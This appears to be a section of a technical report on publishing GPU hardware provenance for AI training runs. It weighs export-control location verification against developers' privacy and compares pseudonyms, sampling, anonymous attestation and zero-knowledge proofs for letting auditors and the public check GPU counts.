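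On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the previously optional Fleet Intelligence service for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. NVIDIA says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about six times as many as the example run uses. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA has not given a start date or a list of GPU models, or said whether BIS will receive data outside audits. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast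 Asia*.

Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that NVIDIA now also requires neoclouds to hand over customer lists, with each customer's capacity needs, before it allocates any GPUs to them. NVIDIA could combine those lists with its sales records and the agent's data to work out which developer was using which machines. NVIDIA also trains its own Nemotron models, so it competes with some of the developers it supplies.

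### What outsiders already know

How much a developer loses by publishing details of its hardware depends on what people already know. Meta and ByteDance have published their cluster sizes and failure figures. Researchers estimate the hardware of companies that publish less. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains public datasets of large AI clusters and data centres, compiled from sources such as company announcements, permits and satellite images.

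For a company like Meta, which has published such figures, a statement that a run used 16,384 H100s would add little except a signature. It would reveal more about a developer that keeps its numbers secret, or a small one whose rented servers don't appear in any dataset. A provenance statement also connects the chip count and dates to a particular model. Public datasets mostly describe sites and clusters, so outsiders often have to guess which model a company trained where.

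A satellite image can show the size of a building and its cooling equipment, but not the certificates that identify the GPUs inside, and company announcements don't list them either. A competitor who already knows that a developer has about 65,000 GPUs would still learn from device lists which GPUs trained which model, which ones failed and which ones the developer shares with other firms. Publishing device identities therefore creates a new risk, while the risk from publishing counts seems modest for most large developers.

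### The case for disclosure

Keeping the identities secret also hinders auditors, who need to link records across runs. A run's coordinator rejects duplicate GPUs within that run, but it doesn't have the lists from other runs. If a developer claimed the same 8,192 GPUs for two runs in the same weeks, someone would have to compare both lists to detect it.

Published identities could also help investigators find diverted chips, which are chips that reach countries or buyers barred by export rules. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. If a shipment disappeared, NVIDIA could match the serial numbers in its sales records to device certificates, and investigators could search published device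 lists for those certificates. A match would give investigators the name of a training service and a date.

A firm that knowingly trained on smuggled GPUs would be unlikely to publish their certificates, so the search would be more likely to find a developer that had unknowingly rented diverted servers. An honest developer could also use its sorted lists to prove that it used none of the missing GPUs in its runs.

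Location verification would cover chips whether or not anyone published a record of what they trained. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University conclude that it is feasible at a "non-trivial cost", and that it would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. They prefer a system based on round-trip times to trusted servers, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They also warn that policymakers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure reported by Voltgrid News, and it can't show who is using a chip.

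CSET recommends that a single organisation be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. That organisation would have a far more complete picture of a developer's covered hardware than provenance records could give. CSET also suggests that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

### US location-verification proposals

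The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Congressional leaders later agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. As of 4 December, the act was not yet law, but Faisal reported that Congress was expected to release the text of the defence bill within days.

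Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the House committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits or inventories would count. Rehman objects that operators could move incriminating equipment before a predictable inspection, and argues for random or very short-notice visits.

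Regular pings would intrude on a developer's privacy more than on-site audits would. An inspector might see a list of serial numbers once or twice a year, whereas pings would give the system's operator a continuous record of which chips were online and roughly where they were.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm this.

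The security of compulsory location features is also disputed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that they would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. In reply to similar criticism, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That clause answers the fear of remote shutdown, but a location system without a kill switch could still leak the locations of a company's chips.

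If Congress passes the committee's wording, the requirement will apply to chips that leave the United States. A developer that bought 16,384 GPUs and kept them in Texas might never have to report their location under the act, while one that rented the same number in Malaysia probably would.

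## Ways to limit linkability and what each costs in evidence

A developer can publish a hardware record without identifying individual GPUs, but each way of doing so either removes a check the public could have made or leaves it to someone the public has to trust. The simplest methods need only ordinary software, while the most ambitious need GPUs that can sign anonymously, which no manufacturer seems to sell.

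### A model and a count

The public statement can give the GPU model and the number of GPUs while the developer keeps the device lists in its archive. An outsider can still check the coordinator's signature and compare the declared training compute with the maximum that many GPUs could perform. But the statement doesn't show that the GPUs exist, so the outsider has to trust the coordinator or an auditor who has seen the evidence.

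A range hides more than an exact number, provided the rest of the statement doesn't reveal the number. The worked statement lists 35,389,440 GPU-hours over 90 days, and dividing by the 2,160 hours in that period gives exactly 16,384 GPUs. The file list of a checkpoint with one file per GPU would also reveal the count. A Merkle proof with 14 hashes would show that the tree has between 8,193 and 16,384 leaves.

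Ranges work best if all developers use the same limits, such as 10,000 to 20,000. If a developer drew a new range around each count, readers would probably guess the midpoint. A wide range weakens the compute check. The example run could have performed at most 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations, but 20,000 H100s could have performed 1.5 × 10²⁶ in the same 90 days. A false declaration of 1.4 × 10²⁶ would therefore look possible to the public.

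### Keyed pseudonyms

Instead of leaving the device lists out, the coordinator can replace each identifier with a pseudonym:

pseudonym = HMAC(run key, UEID)

HMAC is a standard way to hash a value with a secret key. Here the secret is the run key, 32 random bytes that the coordinator generates for each run, so a GPU keeps its pseudonym throughout a run and gets an unrelated one in the next. Guessing serial numbers no longer works, because an attacker would also have to guess the key.

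The hash of the device identity certificate is a safer input than the UEID, which a firmware update might change. Gu and colleagues describe the certificate as unique to the device.

If the developer published a list of pseudonyms for each interval, an outsider could count the entries, see which GPUs stayed from one interval to the next, and total the 17,184 distinct pseudonyms. But a pseudonym looks like a random string, so a dishonest developer could invent 16,384 of them or list one GPU twice under two keys. An auditor with the run key and the evidence can detect both by recomputing every pseudonym.

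The lists would also show outsiders how often each GPU dropped out and came back. The coordinator can prevent this by deriving a separate key for each interval from the run key, but then only the auditor can confirm the number of distinct GPUs. Outsiders can still use timing to link runs. If 800 pseudonyms disappear from one developer's lists one day and 800 new ones appear in another's the next, a competitor may well guess that a provider moved the servers.

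The developer can't take the key back after handing it over. Anyone who obtains it can test any certificate they hold against the published lists, so a leak to a cloud provider would expose every GPU the provider had supplied. An auditor could reduce this risk by using the key only on the developer's premises.

### Salted leaves and a random sample

The developer can publish only the roots of the hash trees and open a few entries for inspection. This works better if the coordinator adds a salt, 32 fresh random bytes, to each leaf:

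leaf = H(0 ‖ salt ‖ device certificate hash ‖ node key hash ‖ evidence hash)

Opening one entry reveals the hash of the leaf next to it, because that hash is part of the proof. Without salts, a verification service that had kept the evidence from admission might be able to rebuild that leaf and recognise the GPU.

The developer publishes the root, and a random draw then selects 300 leaves. For each, the developer supplies the salt, the entry, the proof and the GPU's evidence. If a fraction *f* of the entries have no valid evidence behind them, the chance of catching one follows the same rule as for replayed training steps:

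chance that *n* checks find at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of entries are false, 300 checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This probability hardly depends on the length of the list, so 300 checks would also be enough for a cluster ten times larger. If only one node in the original cluster were false, with its eight entries, 300 checks would find it only about 14 per cent of the time. The evidence for the sampled entries takes up about 1.7 MB, compared with 82 MB for all the evidence.

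The random draw has to come from an outside source, such as a public randomness service, after the developer publishes the root. If the root determined the sample, a developer with 1 per cent false entries could keep changing the salts and rebuilding the tree until the sample contained no false entries. That would take about 20 attempts on average, each well under a second.

Sampling is much worse at finding duplicates, because both copies have to be in the sample. The chance that 300 random openings expose a pair is only about 5 per cent if 164 entries repeat other entries, and about 94 per cent if a developer listed 8,192 GPUs twice. Opening neighbouring entries would help if the list is sorted, since copies would then be side by side, but a sample can't establish that the whole list is sorted.

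Publishing the sample would also link runs. If a developer opened 300 entries from each of two runs on the same 16,384 GPUs, about five GPUs would appear in both samples. The capture-recapture formula would estimate a fleet of 18,000 GPUs from five matches. The developer should therefore show the sample only to an auditor, who would learn the identities of less than 2 per cent of the GPUs. The auditor should also sample only a few of the 341 intervals, because fresh samples from all of them would together include almost every GPU.

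### Keys that many machines share

AMD's VLEK is a signing key shared by all of a cloud provider's similar processors, so the hardware's signature does not reveal which server produced it. According to enclaive, a confidential-computing company, Amazon's machines sign with the VLEK, while Microsoft Azure's and Google's machines sign with the chip's own key.

An outsider can still check that a genuine AMD processor at a named provider signed each report, but can't tell how many servers were used, because one server could have signed all 2,048 reports. The operator also has to mask the CHIP_ID, or each report will still identify the processor that signed it.

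The provider's name appears in the certificate, so a competitor would learn which company the developer rents from. AMD can still tell the machines apart because it issues the key material separately for each chip.

A provider could restore some of the counting by putting a keyed pseudonym for each server in HOST_DATA, a 32-byte field in SEV-SNP reports that the hypervisor fills when it launches a VM. The processor would sign the pseudonym without checking it, so the count would be only as reliable as the provider.

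Shared keys also make a break-in more serious. The survey *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning* (2023) describes the extreme case in which every protected machine has the same secret key. One compromised machine could then make the whole attestation scheme ineffective. A stolen VLEK would do less damage, but the thief could forge reports for every similar machine at the affected provider.

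None of this hides the GPUs, because each GPU's reports can still be traced to its own identity certificate. A node with a VLEK-signed host report and eight ordinary GPU reports is therefore as easy to track as before.

The owner of an Intel host can reset its platform identity between runs, but a reset during a run would let a dishonest developer admit one server twice. Rezabek and colleagues note that Intel platforms also have a permanent registration ID, so including that ID in the record would make runs linkable despite the reset.

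### Anonymous attestation

Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) lets a chip prove that it is genuine without showing which chip it is. The Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the TPM standard, developed it for TPMs, and Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, in *One TPM to Bind Them All*, report that millions of chips implement it. In outline:

1. The chip uses its ordinary identity to convince an issuer that it is genuine. The issuer then gives it a credential for a secret key that never leaves the chip.
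2. To sign, the chip randomises the credential, so that it looks different every time, and proves that it holds a certified key without revealing the key.
3. The verifier checks the signature with one public key that covers the whole group.

The issuer knows which chip received each credential. But *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2025) says the issuer can't recognise the randomised version, even if it cooperates with the verifier.

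A chip can also attach a pseudonym that stays fixed within a chosen scope:

pseudonym = H(basename)^(secret key)

The basename is a label for the scope. H turns it into an element of a mathematical group, and the chip raises that element to the power of its secret key. There is no known practical way to recover the key from the result. *A Framework for Efficient Lattice based DAA* explains that anyone can link two signatures if a chip uses the same basename for both, but that using a new or empty basename for each signature makes them unlinkable.

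Each GPU would have one pseudonym for the whole example run if the basename were "run-7". If 16,384 valid signatures had different pseudonyms, at least 16,384 certified GPUs must have signed, and anyone could check this without trusting the developer. HMAC pseudonyms can't provide this evidence, because the coordinator computes them without any GPU attesting to them. The next run would use a different basename, so the public couldn't link pseudonyms across the two runs.

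Some versions of DAA omit the basename. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2021), a specification for login devices, omits it because each login key belongs to a single website and the attestation must not link a person's accounts. In a training record, the same omission would let one GPU produce all 16,384 signatures.

#### Anonymity, wiring and stolen keys

Birkholz and colleagues set two conditions for anonymity: the group must be large, and the evidence must not identify the device. GPU wiring evidence would probably fail the second condition. A version 3.0 token can list the PDIs of the four switches in a node, and only eight GPUs connect to those switches. A GPU that reported its switches could therefore be narrowed down to one of eight, and a competitor could follow the node from run to run. The developer would have to show the PDI lists only to the auditor or prove that they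 match without revealing them.

Anonymity also makes it harder to exclude a compromised chip. If the verifier knows the stolen key, it can recognise and reject signatures made with it. If it doesn't, EPID, Intel's variant of DAA, lets the verifier publish a list of suspicious signatures, and each chip has to prove that it made none of them. Each chip needs one proof per listed signature, so a list of 1,000 would require about 16 million proofs for the example cluster.

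The TPM versions have had serious flaws. Researchers showed that software on the host could use the TPM 2.0 commands to learn about the chip's secret key. This could reduce the strength of a typical curve from 128 bits to 85, and an attacker who took over the host could identify its earlier anonymous signatures. Camenisch and colleagues proposed changes to the commands to close the leak, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted some of them. Whitefield, Chen and colleagues analysed the standardised elliptic-curve version with an automated proof tool. They found that it was secure if no TPM was compromised, but that one compromised TPM broke the expected authentication and secrecy for all of them. They proposed a small fix and verified it.

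#### Support in GPUs

No GPU appears to support DAA. NVIDIA's GPUs attest over SPDM, a protocol from the industry group DMTF. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) lists new signature algorithms that should resist quantum computers, but no anonymous ones. A test procedure from the test equipment maker SANBlaze offers a device more than a dozen signature options under SPDM 1.4, all of them ordinary. Work on a common format has also stalled. Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2026) revised their draft in March, and it expired on 3 September during the working group's last call for comments.

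A developer could use DAA in the servers' TPMs instead, and 2,048 pseudonyms would show that at least 2,048 TPMs took part. But a TPM costs far less than an eight-GPU server and can't attest to the GPUs, so a dishonest developer could inflate the count by buying more TPMs.

Anonymous tokens could work with existing GPUs. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) describes a scheme for collecting statistics from personal devices, in which two organisations split the work of providing tokens. The attester sees each device's identity, checks its evidence and limits how many tokens it can get. The issuer creates the tokens without learning which devices requested them, and the attester never sees the tokens or their purpose. If each GPU could get only one token per run, 16,384 tokens would represent 16,384 GPUs. The public would have to trust the attester to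 enforce the limit, and the developer would have to trust the two organisations not to combine their records.

### A zero-knowledge count

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the example run, the developer could prove that it knows 16,384 different certificates that lead to NVIDIA's root, and that each certified GPU signed a report for this run. The proof could also show that these GPUs are the leaves under the published root. Anyone could check the proof, and it would work with the signatures GPUs already produce.

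To show that the certificates are different, the proof sorts them and confirms that each is larger than the one before, which takes 16,383 comparisons. Checking the signatures takes far more work. Each GPU has three of its own, on the report, the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate, for a total of 49,152.

No one seems to have published measurements of such a proof for thousands of devices. Rezabek and colleagues propose a related proof that would show that a server's certificate chain belongs to an approved cloud provider without naming the provider. They expect it to fit comfortably in a confidential VM's memory but did not measure the resources it would use, and they think persuading providers to publish the lists it needs would be harder.

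If we assume that each signature takes one second to prove, the example would take about 14 hours on one machine. That would be practical once per run, and the developer could divide the work among many machines. Covering the GPU reports from every 72-minute check would mean proving about 29.5 million signatures, which would take nearly a year on one machine at the same speed.

The coordinator can get much the same result with almost no extra work by counting the certificates inside its confidential VM and signing only the total. Rezabek and colleagues suggest this for their location check, where the VM would release only a yes or no. A zero-knowledge proof is still better for a reader who doubts that the VM is secure, which is reasonable if the developer owns the building and could tamper with the coordinator's hardware.

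### Why a test for duplicates also links runs

Suppose a developer claims the same 8,192 GPUs for two runs in the same weeks. A public test can detect this only if its result shows whether two records share a GPU. Anyone can then apply the test to two honest records, such as one from March and one from September, and learn whether the runs shared hardware. No cryptographic scheme can prevent this, because the test result itself reveals the link.

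To expose cloned identities, Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public registry of the TPM attestation keys that servers use, with the issuer and a timestamp for each key. Anyone who could check the registry for reused keys would also be able to track the growth of a provider's fleet. To make hardware harder to trace, they suggest anonymous credentials.

A shared scope limits linkability to a set period. If every developer used the calendar week as the DAA basename, a GPU would show the same pseudonym in every run it took part in that week, and a new one the following week. The public couldn't connect a March run with a September one. But a GPU moved legitimately from one run to another within the same week would look like a double claim, and competitors would learn that the hardware had moved.

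Shorter scopes reduce linkability but also provide less evidence. If every 72-minute check had a new scope, an honest GPU would almost never appear in two runs under one pseudonym. However, a cheat could use the same GPUs to answer for one run in one round and for another run in the next, provided both coordinators tolerated missed checks. The public also could not count the distinct GPUs used over a whole run, because every pseudonym would change 20 times a day.

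With existing GPUs, the coordinator might imitate a shared scope by hashing each device certificate together with the week, but anyone who already had the certificates could compute the same hashes and identify the GPUs. Preventing this requires adding a secret to the hash. If the GPU can't use its own secret for this purpose, someone else has to hold one for all the developers.

A trusted auditor could compare the device lists privately and report only whether any GPU was in two runs at once. The public would see no links, but the auditor would hold detailed information about several competitors' fleets and become an obvious target for theft. If two developers used different auditors, neither auditor could find the GPUs the developers shared. The auditor's report should also leave out the number of shared GPUs, because a competitor could use it to estimate fleet size.

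The two organisations in the token scheme could divide this knowledge. If the attester allowed each GPU one token a week, a developer couldn't use the same GPU in two runs that week, and the attester wouldn't know which run had received the token. A developer with a legitimate reason to move a GPU to another run would have to wait until the next week. The attester would still see every participating developer's GPUs.

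### Two editions of the example statement

For now, the most practical arrangement is probably to publish a short statement and give an auditor the full one. SLSA's draft Build Environment track has a similar rule for the images that build machines start from. If an image's full provenance has to stay private, its producer must instead distribute a verification summary, a signed statement that someone checked the provenance.

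Both editions of the example have the same subject and build definition, apart from any dependency hashes that might identify the cluster. The public edition's run details could look like this:

```json
"runDetails": {
  "builder": {
    "id": "https://lab.example/builders/confidential-training/v1"
  },
  "metadata": {
    "invocationId": "run-7-4b0c92e6",
    "lab_hardware": { "attestedGpuRange": "10000-20000" }
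  },
  "byproducts": [
    { "name": "inventory-history.json", "digest": { "sha256": "9e07..." } },
    { "name": "auditor-edition.json", "digest": { "sha256": "b6f4..." } }
  ]
}
```

The auditor's edition adds the dates, the exact counts and the other files:

```json
"runDetails": {
  "builder": {
    "id": "https://lab.example/builders/confidential-training/v1"
  },
  "metadata": {
    "invocationId": "run-7-4b0c92e6",
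    "startedOn": "2026-06-01T00:00:00Z",
    "finishedOn": "2026-08-30T00:00:00Z",
    "lab_hardware": {
      "minAttestedGpus": 16384,
      "maxAttestedGpus": 16384,
      "distinctGpus": 17184,
      "gpuHours": 35389440
    },
    "lab_salt": "c90a..."
  },
  "byproducts": [
    {
      "name": "inventory-history.json",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9e07..." },
      "annotations": { "intervalCount": 341 }
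    },
    { "name": "rank-tables.json", "digest": { "sha256": "0b95..." } },
    { "name": "network-map.json", "digest": { "sha256": "d7a3..." } }
  ]
}
```

The hash of the history file ties the two editions to the same device lists. It differs from the hash in the earlier example because the leaves now contain salts. The public edition also includes a hash of the auditor's edition, so the developer can't later show two auditors different versions. The random bytes in the lab_salt field prevent a competitor who knows the other fields from trying GPU counts until this hash matches.

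The public edition leaves out the network map's hash, because two runs on the same unchanged cluster would have the same hash. It also leaves out the dates, so an outsider cannot calculate a compute ceiling. A regulator who needs that figure would have to see the auditor's edition.

The auditor also receives the device lists, the salts and the evidence, and then:

1. hashes the auditor's edition and compares the result with the public edition;
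2. confirms that both editions contain the same hash for the history file;
3. rebuilds the roots from the lists and salts, and checks the evidence;
4. counts the GPUs and confirms that the number attested at once stayed within the public range;
5. signs a verification summary for the hospital group.

The hospital group can check that the summary and the public edition refer to its checkpoint, but it has to trust the auditor on the exact number of GPUs.

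### Who can check what

The table shows who could check each claim under each option, assuming the auditor has the full evidence wherever that evidence identifies individual GPUs.

| Option | The GPUs are genuine | Number of distinct GPUs | One GPU claimed in two runs | Works with existing GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and count or range | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor | Yes |
| Keyed pseudonyms | Auditor | Auditor; the public can count only pseudonyms | Auditor with both runs' evidence | Yes |
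| Salted leaves, 300 opened | Anyone who sees the sample, with a 95% chance of noticing 1% false entries | Auditor; the sample misses most scattered duplicates | Auditor with both full lists | Yes |
| Provider-wide keys | Nobody; the public can check the host processors | Nobody | Nobody | No, only AMD hosts |
| Anonymous attestation, one scope per run | Public | Public | Nobody | No |
| Anonymous attestation, one shared scope per week | Public | Public, for each week separately | Public, if both claims fall in the same week | No |
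| Zero-knowledge count | Public | Public | Auditor | In principle, at an unmeasured cost |
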